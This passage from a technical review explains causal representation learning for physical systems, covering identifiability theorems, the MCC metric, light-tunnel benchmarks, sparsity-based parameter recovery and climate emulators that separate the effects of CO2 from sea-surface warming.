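More information about how the data arose can rule out the wrong variables. Suppose someone turns up the red light by two standard deviations before taking a second set of photographs. The average of r rises by 2 and b is unaffected, but u and v both rise by 1.41. If the analyst knows that only one variable changed, she can reject u and v. A sensor that detects only red light would also help, because r is the only variable that affects both the sensor and the camera. Knowing the physical law that connects the hidden variables to the measurements could also help.

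### Parameters of a differential equation as hidden variables

The hidden variables can also be physical constants. In *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024) consider many recordings of systems that obey the same differential equation. Each recording has its own parameters, θ, which stay constant throughout. For example, a robot arm might pick up an object of a different mass in each recording. Solving the equation maps θ to a trajectory, so the solver serves as f, and estimating θ means recovering hidden variables.

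The two fields' assumptions also match. An equation must have exactly one solution for each θ, which makes f deterministic. Different parameters must produce different trajectories, which makes f injective. The second condition fails for dx/dt = a·b·x, because doubling a and halving b does not change the trajectory, but it holds if the modeller treats the product ab as a single parameter.

What the data determine then depends on what the modeller knows:

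| Known in advance | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|
| The form of the equation | Every parameter |
| Which recordings share certain parameters, but not the equation | The shared parameters as a group, possibly mixed together |
| Neither | In general, none of the parameters |

When the equation is known, the modeller solves it with trial parameters and adjusts them until the solution matches the recording. The guarantee that these parameters are correct follows almost directly from the assumption that different parameters give different trajectories. Still, it applies to many existing methods for learning equations, whose developers had not said when their parameters would be correct. Yao and colleagues recovered the parameters accurately in simulations of 63 standard systems and a pole balanced on a cart.

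When the equation is unknown, a network g reads pairs of recordings, x and x′, that share some parameters. A second network, F, reconstructs each recording from g's output. Training minimises

‖g(x)ₛ − g(x′)ₛ‖² + ‖F(g(x)) − x‖² + ‖F(g(x′)) − x′‖²

where the subscript s marks the part of the output reserved for shared parameters. The first term makes that part agree across the pair. On its own, it would allow the network to output a constant, so the other two terms make the output retain enough information to rebuild the recordings.

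Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated winds, using recordings from different places in simulations that had the same atmospheric layer thickness. A classifier identified the thickness almost perfectly from the reserved part of the output and poorly from the rest, as expected from the theory. They also applied the method to measured sea-surface temperatures. Both applications required knowing which recordings shared a parameter, and this knowledge replaces the missing equation.

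### How changing conditions identify the variables

Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, use environments instead of pairs. They start with a broad population of physical states, the base distribution. Each environment favours states whose hidden quantities lie near chosen values. A state in which a quantity equals c receives the weight

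exp[−(c − μ)²/(2σ²)]

where μ is the preferred value and σ sets how strictly the environment selects. The quantities and the way they produce the measurements stay the same in every environment.

The unknown function f affects a measurement's probability density in the same way in both environments, so it cancels when we divide the density in one environment by the density in the other. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with a squared term and a linear term for each quantity, and no products of different quantities.

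This rule excludes mixtures. If an environment selects more strictly on r alone, it adds −½r² to the log ratio. In terms of u and v, this is −¼u² − ½uv − ¼v², which breaks the rule because it contains the product uv. But if every environment selects equally strictly on both colours, the added term is −½(r² + b²), which equals −½(u² + v²), so the mixture fits as well as the true variables.

The theorem therefore has two main conditions for recovering n quantities from n + 2 environments:

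- The environments change how strictly they select on the quantities in n independent ways.
- For each quantity, the preferred values vary in a way that changes in strictness do not explain.

Two quantities require four environments, and the base distribution can be one of them. To prove the theorem, Duffy and colleagues take weighted sums of the log ratios. For most weights, the sum has a flat point, where small changes in the quantities have no effect on it. If the weights cancel the squared term of one quantity, only that quantity's linear term remains and the flat point disappears. Any two models that fit the data must agree on the weights at which this happens, and the proof shows they can then differ only in the order, scale and offset of their quantities.

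So a network might return 7 − 2 × damping as its first output and half the spring constant as its second. A researcher can't tell from the data alone which output is which or how to convert them to physical units. Even after identifying the outputs, the researcher needs two examples with known values to calibrate each one.

An earlier theorem required every pair of quantities to have an environment that selects on one but not the other. Duffy and colleagues remove this requirement because the same quantities usually govern a physical system in every environment.

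Duffy and colleagues train a network to distinguish each environment's samples from those of a reference environment. The classifier may use only linear and squared terms of the network's outputs, as in the true log ratio. One can also infer the number of hidden quantities from the data. When they gave the network two, three or four outputs for a system with two hidden quantities, it always used only two directions.

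### The mean correlation coefficient

The usual score for learned variables is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable zⱼ with one learned variable, takes the size of the correlation in each pair, and averages over the d pairs. The score is the average for the best possible pairing π:

MCC = max over π of (1/d)·Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

For example, suppose the first learned variable has a correlation of 0.2 with the spring constant and −0.8 with the damping, and the second has correlations of 0.9 and 0.3. Pairing the second variable with the spring constant and the first with the damping gives a mean absolute correlation of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The opposite pairing gives 0.25, so the MCC is 0.85. The MCC does not depend on the order, sign, scale or offset of the learned variables, so it suits a theorem that does not determine these.

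MCC can be fairly high even when the learned variables completely mix the true ones. The variables u and v each have a correlation of 0.71 with both r and b, so they score 0.71 although neither represents a single colour. The score can also be misleadingly high when the true variables are correlated with each other. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which tests whether each learned variable measures only the causal variables it should and counts the mismatches.

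### Springs, magnets and a quantum model

Duffy and colleagues tested their method on these simulated systems:

| System | Hidden quantities | MCC, selected environments | MCC, base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator | Spring constant, damping | 0.895 | 0.708 |
| Rod struck by a ball | Angular momentum, bounciness | 0.810 | 0.746 |
| Ising magnet | Magnetisation | – | 0.985 |
| Ising antiferromagnet | Alternating magnetisation | – | 0.988 |
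| Three-dimensional XY magnet | Magnetisation | – | 0.935 |
| Schwinger model, 6–10 sites | Average electric field | – | 0.879–0.924 |
| Schwinger model, 12 and 14 sites | Average electric field | – | 0.917 and 0.923 |

For the oscillator, the network received 50 points from each trajectory, and the amplitude and phase also varied at random. The three selected environments were centred on (spring constant, damping) values of (1, 1), (3.5, 1) and (1, 3.5).

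The score of 0.895 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the selected environments form three tight clusters. If the score is computed over all three together, two outputs that only identified a trajectory's cluster would score about 0.99. The base distribution is a better test. The score there is 0.708, about what an equal mixture of two independent variables would give. The network may have mixed the spring constant with the damping, but noisy estimates of each could produce the same score.

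Duffy and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct trajectories from the two outputs. Adding noise to either output raised the reconstruction error about 28-fold, so both contain information about the motion. However, the error would also rise if each output were an equal mixture of the physical variables.

The settings may not satisfy the theorem's first condition either. Duffy and colleagues report a single spread for each variable, 0.1 for the spring constant and 0.2 for the damping. If these apply to all three selected environments, the strictness of selection changes in only one way, but the theorem requires two. Some mixtures of the spring constant and damping would then fit the data perfectly.

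The collision results may have the same problem, and the scores varied widely between runs. The network also received the rod's angular velocity directly, which makes the angular momentum easier to find. However, maps of the two outputs showed that one mainly followed the rod's initial angular velocity and the other the bounciness, which is better evidence of separation than the oscillator results.

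An Ising magnet is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. It has only one hidden quantity, so the network cannot mix it with another. Below a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, most of the tiny magnets point the same way. The network took grids of 784 tiny magnets as input, and its output followed the magnetisation closely as the temperature crossed the critical value.

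However, the network may have learned something other than magnetisation that also changes at the transition. At equilibrium, temperature affects the probability of a pattern only through the pattern's energy, so an ideal classifier of hot and cold patterns would need only the energy. Energy rises as magnetisation falls, so a high correlation with magnetisation does not rule out that the network learned energy. Comparing its responses to patterns with the same energy but different magnetisation would help to show which it learned.

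The Schwinger model describes quantum electrodynamics in one dimension of space. Duffy and colleagues trained the network on lattices of 6, 8 and 10 sites, and it did about as well on lattices of 12 and 14. This tests generalisation, because memorised details of the small lattices would not help on larger ones. However, the network's inputs were averages of chosen local measurements rather than raw data, and the electric field can be calculated from these averages with a simple sum.

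### How much the choice of environments supplies

Duffy and colleagues built the oscillator's environments from known spring constants and dampings, although they call their method unsupervised and the network never receives the true value for any individual sample. An experimenter who can sort trajectories this way already knows which two quantities matter and roughly what their values are. The method adds a way to estimate both quantities from a new trajectory.

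The magnet example is closer to a real discovery, since anyone can change the temperature without knowing about magnetisation. But Duffy and colleagues chose temperatures around 1.5 and 3.5, on either side of the transition, and did the same with the particle mass in the Schwinger model. Comparing two temperatures on the same side would give the network much less information about the transition.

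The method can therefore find a variable that explains a difference between known conditions, but only if someone chooses conditions that make the variable change. If two quantities changed together in every environment, the method could not separate them, just as no passive record could separate the effects of temperature and moisture on Kraus's plate.

### A lamp, two polarisers and a camera

Duffy and colleagues tested their method only on simulations. Real images rarely come with the true values of the hidden variables, which are needed to check what a network has recovered. *CausalVerse* (2025) describes this as a choice between realism and precise evaluation, and provides detailed simulated scenes. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, get both by using a physical device with known settings.

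The device is a light tunnel, a long closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. A computer sets the lamp's red, green and blue brightness and the angles of two polarising filters between the lamp and the camera. These five settings are the hidden variables. Other sensors measure the lamp's electric current, the filters' angles and the light at several points.

A polarising filter passes light that vibrates in one direction. According to Malus' law, the share of light that gets through the second filter after passing the first is

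cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles. All of it gets through when the angles are equal, a quarter at a difference of 60°, and none at 90°. The simplest image model in *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the tunnel, multiplies all three colours by this factor.

Under that model alone, the five settings would be impossible to recover, because a lamp set to 200 in every colour with the filters 60° apart would look the same as a lamp set to 50 with the filters aligned. The real tunnel provides more information because its filters never block all the light, they dim some colours more than others, and reflections from their frames create a halo that reveals each filter's position.

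Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on images labelled with the true settings and confirmed that the images contain enough information to recover them. The network predicted the settings of new images with an R² of 0.976. The system is also simple enough for another small network to produce realistic images from the five settings. They used this second network as a noise-free simulator so they could run each method on both real and simulated data.

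A computer chooses the settings, so the causal relations between them are artificial. The experiment tests whether methods can handle a real f, but not whether the methods' assumptions about causal relations hold in nature.

### Three methods on the light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families, partly based on which methods had usable code. They generated the settings to match each method's assumptions.

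| Method | Extra information it uses | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Environments that each change one variable | MCC 0.891 | MCC 0.285 |
| Multiview | Different sensors that share some variables | Finds colours, not angles | Finds colours, not angles |
| CITRIS | Which variable someone changed at each time step | R² 0.120 | R² 0.092 |

The contrastive method used 10,000 images from ordinary operation and 10,000 from each of five environments in which the average of one setting had shifted. On simulated images, it recovered the variables fairly well, and its causal graph had 2 errors, counting a reversed arrow as two. On real images, the error count rose to 7.6, and five runs from different random starts produced very different graphs. A correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of a variable's variation.

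The multiview method looks for what different measurements have in common, the principle that Yao and colleagues apply to trajectories. It recovered the lamp's colours, which affect both the camera and the first light sensors. It failed to recover one filter's angle, which affects both the camera and an angle sensor, because its image network did not extract the angle. This should have been easier than recovering the colours, since the sensor measures the angle almost directly. The same image network recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it on labelled images, so neither the images nor the network's size explains the failure.

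CITRIS learns from a sequence of images, here 80,000 for training, and from labels showing which setting someone changed at each step. Ideally, the outputs assigned to a variable would predict that variable with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. On real data, the average R² for the right variable was 0.092, while the highest R² for a wrong one was 0.620. Gamella and colleagues left out one of CITRIS's original selection steps because it needs the true settings, which a real user would not have.

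### Noise, assumptions and training

Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's collapse to noise. The method's theory can allow noise that is added to the image, but its implementation assumes that the settings determine the image exactly. In the tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in a complicated way. The camera also adds noise. The strength of the noise at the camera depends on the filters' angles, so a model with additive noise would be wrong too.

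This explanation is plausible because the method has to detect small shifts in hidden variables and noise makes them harder to see. But the simulated images come from a neural network, which may have smoothed away other details as well. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation directly.

The multiview method and CITRIS did equally badly without noise, so noise cannot be their main problem. The multiview method even succeeded in the one case that violates its assumptions, where different lamp colours can give similar readings on the first light sensors. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and training that fails to find the right solution. They tried many training settings and reproduced the methods' original results on synthetic data, but they could not rule out that another network design would work.

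A method that fails on a system as simple as the tunnel will probably fail on more complicated ones, though passing this test would not guarantee success elsewhere. The methods also proved fragile in the test. The contrastive method, for example, failed in early trials just because the noise in the causal model did not average zero.

Duffy and colleagues' method also learns by contrasting environments. The theorem they extend comes from largely the same researchers as the contrastive method in the tunnel test. Like that method, the theorem assumes that hidden variables determine the measurements exactly, so noise like the tunnel's is an obvious next test for Duffy and colleagues' method.

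Later work on the tunnel has mostly set easier or different tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set to predict how the red light affects a sensor, but it takes the lamp's settings as inputs and so does not have to recover them from images. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) infers the lamp's colour and the factor cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) from real images in another data set from the tunnel. It uses a simplified optical model and estimates this one factor instead of two separate angles. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) also combines a simplified optical model with real images. The optical models in the last two papers provide much of what the methods in the 2025 test had to learn.

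### Recovering a group of variables

Another response is to aim for a weaker result. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) note in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that the strongest general theorems assume each intervention changes exactly one variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, and that interventions come in matched pairs that differ enough. These theorems also assume that the samples are independent and the number of hidden variables is known.

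Acartürk and colleagues drop the requirements on individual interventions and recover the changed variables as a group. Suppose every intervention in a system like the light tunnel changes two or three of the lamp's colours together. The method could separate the colours from the filters' angles, though it might not separate red from green. The method does not require knowing which variables each intervention changed.

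The theorem still requires that the effects of the interventions, taken together, vary in as many independent directions as there are variables in the group. The group must also contain all the direct causes of its members. For instance, if the outdoor temperature normally determines a heater's power and interventions change only that power, the group is incomplete without the temperature.

They then applied the method to images of a simulated robot, where successive images are not independent and the number of hidden variables is uncertain. The learned group retained substantial information about the robot's pose. A group may be enough to detect that the pose has changed, but predicting the effect of moving one joint requires separating the joints.

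### Parameters that affect only a few variables

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) separates individual parameters without environments or a known equation. The method relies on sparsity, meaning that a physical parameter usually affects only part of a system. Suppose one parameter affects only x₀ and another affects only x₁, so the graph of these effects has two arrows. If a network instead stores half the sum of the parameters and half their difference, x₀ and x₁ each depend on both stored values, and the graph needs four arrows. Choosing the model with the fewest arrows therefore favours the true parameters.

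This works only if the true graph is sparse enough. Under their theorem, the data determine a parameter, up to a smooth invertible change of scale, if no other parameter affects everything the first one affects. The theorem also requires, among other things, that the parameters influence the motion in sufficiently different ways.

A parameter's influence can also come and go. One of their test systems is a particle with separate horizontal and vertical damping, attached to a spring that goes slack near the centre:

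| State of the spring | What affects horizontal motion | What affects vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched | Horizontal damping, spring | Vertical damping, spring |
| Slack | Horizontal damping | Vertical damping |

A single graph for all states has to include every arrow in the first row. In that graph, the spring affects everything that the horizontal damping affects, so the data do not determine the damping. A graph that changes with the state solves this problem because only the damping acts on the particle while the spring is slack. Similarly, a ball's mass may matter only when the ball hits another ball.

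Baumgartner and colleagues learn such graphs with a transformer, a network whose attention mechanism calculates how much each part of the input should draw on every other part. Their version can switch off connections between parts depending on the current state. One network estimates the parameters from a trajectory, and the transformer uses them to predict the motion from the starting state. Training minimises the number of connecting paths while keeping the other losses, mainly the prediction error, below a set limit.

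The tests used four simulated systems of particles, springs and colliding balls, with eight random starts for each. The new method consistently separated the parameters in all four, with scores close to 1 in the two systems where a fixed graph is enough. A method with a fixed graph also did well in those two but not in the others. An ordinary transformer did well on the colliding balls, perhaps because attention already favours sparse connections, but it was unreliable elsewhere. All the methods predicted the motion about equally well, so prediction error would not have shown which ones had found the true parameters.

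These tests were easier than the light tunnel in that the network received the positions and velocities of simulated objects instead of images. The theory also assumes motion without noise, and the number of parameters must be known in advance.

Sparsity would not have helped with Duffy and colleagues' oscillator, because the spring constant and the damping both affect the motion of the same mass at almost every moment. Separating them requires different information, such as data from environments in which they vary independently.

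## Predicting how the climate responds to unseen forcings

The historical climate record has little data in which causes vary independently, because the main drivers of climate have changed together and nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole planet.

Climate scientists distinguish forcing from internal variability. A forcing is an outside influence on the climate's energy balance, such as added carbon dioxide (CO₂), soot from fires or a change in sunlight. Internal variability is fluctuation in the climate that occurs without any change in forcing. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and affects weather around the world.

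Physical climate models can simulate forcings that have never occurred, but they are slow. An emulator, a model trained to reproduce a physical model's output, is roughly 100 times faster. It is most useful for forcings that nobody has simulated yet, but these are missing from its training data.

### Why a good weather forecast is not enough

A six-hour forecast starts from temperatures that already include the warming from past emissions. CO₂ adds very little warming in six hours, so an emulator can forecast well even if its estimate of CO₂'s effect is badly wrong.

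Suppose the air warms by 1 K whenever the sea surface does, and CO₂ has no further effect on the air if the sea's temperature stays the same. In the record, the sea warms by 1 K each time CO₂ rises by 100 parts per million (ppm). An emulator that learns an effect a for the sea and b for CO₂ fits perfectly if a + b = 1:

| Effect of 1 K of sea warming (a) | Effect of 100 ppm of CO₂ (b) | Both together, as in the record | Sea 4 K warmer, CO₂ unchanged |
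|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K (true) | 0 K | 1 K | 4 K |
| 0.5 K | 0.5 K | 1 K | 2 K |
| −0.2 K | 1.2 K | 1 K | −0.8 K |

Real emulators make this mistake. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), which simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps. Both were trained on output from SHiELD, a physical model of the atmosphere developed by a US government laboratory. The first version was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020 and reproduced that period accurately. When the sea surface was made 4 K warmer and CO₂ was kept at historical levels, this version predicted slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land.

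The second version was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent CO₂ level. It did well at three times that level, which was not in its training data. But after a sudden quadrupling, its atmosphere jumped almost immediately to the state that matches a fully warmed ocean. Rainfall fell by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times too much, mainly because of a physical constraint. Water vapour rose far too fast, and the rule that conserves moisture balanced the budget by cutting the rain.

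### A causal emulator of internal variability

Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, try to learn the causes inside the climate system. Their emulator, PICABU, applies causal representation learning to monthly maps of surface temperature. The maps come from 800 simulated years of NorESM2, a Norwegian climate model, with pre-industrial forcing. PICABU works as follows:

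1. **Learn regional variables.** It assigns each point on the map to one of 90 hidden variables. The weights that link points to variables are never negative, and any two variables' lists of weights have a dot product of zero. This is possible only if no point has a positive weight in both lists, so each point has a single "parent".
2. **Learn a causal graph.** A region's next value depends on the values of certain regions in the previous five months. A constraint limits the number of arrows.
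3. **Preserve the data's statistics.** Besides fitting the maps, training compares the predicted range of outcomes for the next month with what happened. It also compares spectra, which measure how much of the variation occurs at each scale of distance or time.
4. **Filter long runs.** PICABU follows 300 possible trajectories. For each one, it draws ten candidates for the next month, turns them into maps and picks one at random. The draw favours candidates that the model considers likely and whose spatial spectrum is close to NorESM2's average.

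Under the single-parent assumption, the data provably determine the graph. On artificial data with a known graph, PICABU recovered the arrows accurately and did slightly better than the method it extends. All the methods in that test received the true number of variables and arrows, which nobody knows for the real climate.

The spectral losses and the filter preserve statistics rather than physical laws. Hickman and colleagues suggest that the filter could also use conserved quantities. The fixed spectrum is reasonable for a stable climate but may be wrong for a warming one, where some regions warm much faster than others.

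They then ran the emulator for long periods and compared its variability with NorESM2's. The table gives standard deviations, in normalised units, for global temperature and for the Niño3.4 index, which tracks El Niño:

| Model | Global temperature | Niño3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| NorESM2 (target) | 0.177 | 0.927 |
| PICABU | 0.277 | 1.05 |
| Without the zero dot products | 0.527 | 0.987 |
| Without the spectral losses | 0.619 | 1.52 |
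| Without the next-month distribution loss | 0.536 | 0.953 |
| Without the limit on arrows | Diverges | Diverges |
| Without the filter | Diverges | Diverges |
| Vision transformer, not causal | 0.458 | 0.620 |
| Regions first, causal discovery second | 0.078 | 0.346 |

PICABU gives the best overall match, but the transformer had a smaller average bias, and the two-stage causal method matched the frequency spectrum of both indices better. PICABU's global temperature still varies over 50% more than it should. The transformer stayed stable without a filter, so a causal graph isn't necessary for a stable run, and in this case it wasn't sufficient either.

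Another test started the emulators from much warmer months, taken from simulations of 2070 to 2100 under three emissions scenarios. PICABU predicted the following month better than the versions without the limit on arrows or the zero dot products, which supports the claim that causal structure helps under distribution shift. The test does not show how PICABU responds to forcing, because its inputs do not include greenhouse gases and the starting maps already contained the warming.

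Hickman and colleagues also ran a counterfactual for an unusually warm November in simulated year 1851. They found the hidden variable for the eastern equatorial Pacific, raised it and left everything else unchanged. The emulator predicted a warmer month across the globe, as expected from a stronger El Niño. They don't report rerunning NorESM2 with a warmer Pacific, which could have shown whether the size and pattern of the change were right.

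### Adding greenhouse gases and aerosols

*Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) extends PICABU to forcings. It adds one global variable above 48 regional ones. CO₂ and methane act on the global variable, which affects every region, while soot and sulphur dioxide act only on the regions where they occur. The filter now favours regional values whose average temperature agrees with the global variable, instead of assuming a fixed spectrum.

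The model learned from the historical period and two scenarios with low and medium emissions, then predicted 85 years of an unseen scenario with higher emissions. A simple baseline, linear pattern scaling, predicts global temperature from greenhouse gases and multiplies it by a fixed map. The figures are in standardised units:

| Model | Average global temperature | Range of global temperature | Range of Niño3.4 |
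|---|---|---|---|
| NorESM2 (target) | 1.24 | 2.51 | 4.23 |
| Full model | 1.41 | 3.27 | 4.72 |
| Aerosols may act on every region | 1.33 | 2.71 | 4.37 |
| Global variable not tied to global temperature | 1.00 | 4.80 | 4.70 |
| Linear pattern scaling | 1.47 | 2.42 | 2.55 |

The full model came closer to the average than pattern scaling, which produced almost no El Niño cycle. Letting aerosols act everywhere, rather than only locally, improved all three figures in the table. But it also made the characteristic El Niño peak disappear from the spectrum, which is the argument for the local restriction.

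Holding CO₂ and methane at their 2015 levels removed most of the long-term warming. Adding soot over East Asia warmed the region and adding sulphur dioxide cooled it, both in the direction physics predicts. Increasing methane, however, cooled the model's world. The paper attributes this to the strong correlation between methane and CO₂, and its framework does not guarantee separate effects for two forcings that enter at the same level. The first experiment could not have revealed the error because it changed both gases together.

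### Varying carbon dioxide at random

One remedy is to break the correlation in the training data by randomizing, as with the coin toss in the heated-room example. Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations with SHiELD in which the sea surface warmed steadily by 1 K a year. Every 30 days, they drew a new CO₂ level at random, from a quarter to four times a central value, which was one, two or four times the recent level.

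They trained emulators with and without the random data, and with and without a constraint that energy be conserved. Each emulator learned from 90 simulated years, so the random data replaced other data. With the random data, the emulator's error was only 0.22 K when the sea was 4 K warmer. It also reproduced the gradual response to a sudden quadrupling of CO₂, including changes in rainfall and in sunlight reflected by clouds, though it doesn't represent clouds explicitly.

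The energy constraint made much less difference. At the end of each six-hour step, it adds the same temperature correction everywhere, so that the atmosphere's energy changes by the amount that flowed in. But the emulator also predicts those flows, and if its predictions are wrong, the budget still balances, but with the wrong numbers, as it did for the room with k at 120. Without the random data, the constraint slowed the false jump but did not remove it, and the emulator had not reached the right climate after ten years. With the random data, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without the constraint.

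The training loss may also contribute to false jumps. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that the energy score, a common loss, pushes an emulator towards the equilibrium for the current forcing instead of a delayed response. Clark and colleagues also trained their successful emulator with an energy score, so suitable data can apparently overcome this tendency.

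Changing one driver at a time also helps examine a finished emulator. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) does this for an ocean emulator under mid-Holocene conditions, about 6,000 years ago. The responses to the separate forcings add up to the full response. That makes the emulator easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that each forcing has the right share, since the effects in every row of the sea and CO₂ table also add up.

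### Supplying the direct effect from physics

Data in which CO₂ varies at random can come only from a simulator. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces those data with knowledge of how CO₂ first acts on the atmosphere. In the sea and CO₂ example, the record determines only that a + b = 1. If we know from physics that b = 0, then a must be 1.

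Their method, ReRoute, starts with a trained emulator G and changes its prediction to

next state = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Here x is the current state, s the CO₂ level, s₀ a fixed reference level, and z the other inputs, such as sea temperature and sea ice. The emulator always receives s₀, so it can no longer use CO₂ as a proxy for a warm ocean. The actual CO₂ level enters only through its direct effect, Γ. ReRoute then trains G further on the original data.

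To obtain Γ, Yao and colleagues use a standard radiation code to calculate how CO₂ changes the heating at each height in an average atmosphere. The effect grows with log(s/s₀), so quadrupling CO₂ has twice the direct effect of doubling it. The emulator still has to learn the rest of the response, including changes in winds, moisture and rain. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) had already added CO₂ heating to an emulator trained on historical data and compared the result with a full physical model. Clark and colleagues report that the emulator predicted the expected fast changes in rainfall and evaporation, but they kept the sea's temperature fixed.

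Yao and colleagues prove that the effect of an intervention is identifiable under these assumptions, and a computer has checked the core of the proof:

- Γ is known for every variable that the driver affects directly.
- The direct effect adds to the other influences and is the same in every state of the system.
- No common cause affects both the driver and the variables downstream of it.
- The responses to values in the record determine the response to the requested value. Outside the recorded range, the data cannot confirm this.

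The third assumption, that the driver has no common cause with anything downstream, is doubtful for historical data because industrial growth has raised CO₂ along with methane and aerosols. The assumption also removes the problem that motivated the method. If it holds, then setting CO₂ to a level in the record gives the same result as selecting the times when CO₂ had that level. The theorem therefore helps mainly with extrapolating to levels outside the record.

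A simpler argument supports the method when the inputs are correlated. If the direct effect is known and additive, subtracting it from the data leaves a function of the other inputs, and the data determine that function wherever they cover those inputs. This argument depends heavily on the effect being additive, but the heating from CO₂ varies with cloud, moisture and temperature, so a Γ calculated for an average atmosphere is only approximate.

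Their first test used a substance that drifts and spreads in two dimensions, with drift speed and spreading rate almost perfectly correlated in training. After 100 steps with new combinations of the two, ReRoute reduced the error in the predicted effect from 0.0784 to 0.0082. However, they calculated Γ from the exact solution of the equation, so the test shows that the construction works with perfect knowledge but gives little evidence about whether it works with partial knowledge.

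The climate tests are more informative. Yao and colleagues started from Clark and colleagues' emulator without random data and used SHiELD simulations as the truth. The error is an average over 51 normalised output variables:

| Test | Original emulator | With ReRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Historical conditions, 2012–2020 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 |
| Historical sea temperatures, CO₂ fixed | 0.0311 | 0.0330 |
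| Sudden quadrupling of CO₂ | 0.1619 | 0.1324 |
| Random CO₂ | 0.1135 | 0.0775 |

ReRoute helped most where CO₂ departed furthest from its usual relation to the sea. It slightly worsened results on the mild test, and its error after a sudden quadrupling of CO₂ was still four times its error under historical conditions. It needed about one-eighteenth of the computing used to train the emulator with random data, but Yao and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of the two. When a simulator is available, random data are probably still the better choice.

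### When nobody can observe the right answer

Researchers can use a simulator to calculate its true response to any forcing, but an emulator trained on that simulator inherits its errors. Even if an emulator perfectly reproduced SHiELD's response to quadrupled CO₂, the real atmosphere might respond differently.

Yao and colleagues also applied ReRoute to a version of ACE trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They simulated the atmosphere from 1940 to 2020 with CO₂ held at its 1940 level but with the actual sea temperatures and sea ice. The original emulator lost much of its warming, especially over land and at high latitudes, while the version with ReRoute kept most of it.

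This is the expected direction, since SHiELD also retains warming in a similar experiment. But no observation can show how much warming should remain, and Yao and colleagues call the test qualitative. An emulator that did not respond to CO₂ at all would retain all the warming and look perfect on their map. ReRoute's design also makes a small change likely, because it removes CO₂ from the emulator's flexible part.

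However, they could check the emulator's ordinary climate against ERA5. For 2001 to 2010, a tracking program found 40.3 tropical cyclones a year in ERA5, 49.8 in the original emulator's output and 43.6 with ReRoute. ReRoute therefore improved the simulation of the climate that occurred, but this is only indirect evidence about how well it simulates a climate with less CO₂.

### Replacing small-scale processes inside a climate model

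Another approach keeps the physical climate model and replaces only its weakest parts. Global models divide the atmosphere into cells about 40 to 100 km wide, while clouds form at scales of 10 to 100 metres. The models therefore use approximate formulas, called parameterisations, for clouds and other small-scale processes. A neural network can learn a better approximation from short, higher-resolution simulations.

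Such networks often use the wrong inputs. *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez et al., 2024) examined networks that predict heating and moistening at 30 heights from 94 inputs. Ordinary networks used temperatures in the stratosphere and upper troposphere to predict heating much lower down, a link that Kühbacher and colleagues consider unphysical. This link may not hold when the climate changes.

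In an earlier solution, Iglesias-Suarez and others ran causal discovery first and then trained a separate network for each output, using only that output's direct causes. This removed the unphysical links, but it takes a lot of computing and expert tuning. Climate data also violate common assumptions of causal discovery, such as independent samples, and *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) warns that applying standard methods directly can easily give misleading results.

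Kühbacher and colleagues' own method needs no separate discovery step:

1. Train a network with a penalty on the weights of its first layer.
2. Measure the total strength of the weights attached to each input.
3. Set the inputs below a threshold to zero and continue training without the penalty.

The method predicted about as well as the causal one and used about a third of the computing. It also selected no inputs for moistening in the cold, dry stratosphere, which makes physical sense. But, like Zou and Tian's penalty on connections, it selects inputs by their predictive value, so it can keep an input that isn't a cause but always varies with one. The training data came from a simulated planet covered in water, with fixed sea temperatures and no seasons, so the two might never have varied separately.

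Choosing the inputs does not ensure that the outputs obey physical laws. Other researchers adapt the network or its loss so that the predictions conserve quantities such as energy or never include negative rainfall. A prediction can meet these constraints and still place heating at the wrong height. For example, moving 10 W/m² of heating from a height of 5 km to 10 km leaves the column's total energy unchanged but can change whether the air rises and forms clouds. A scheme may therefore need restrictions on both its inputs and its outputs.

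### Accurate offline, unstable in a running model

Kühbacher and colleagues tested their networks offline, by giving them correct atmospheric states and checking one prediction at a time. In a running climate model, each prediction changes the next state the network receives. An offline test can give the same score whether the model shrinks an error by 1% at every half-hour step, so that it fades, or amplifies it by 1%, so that it grows 28-fold in a week.

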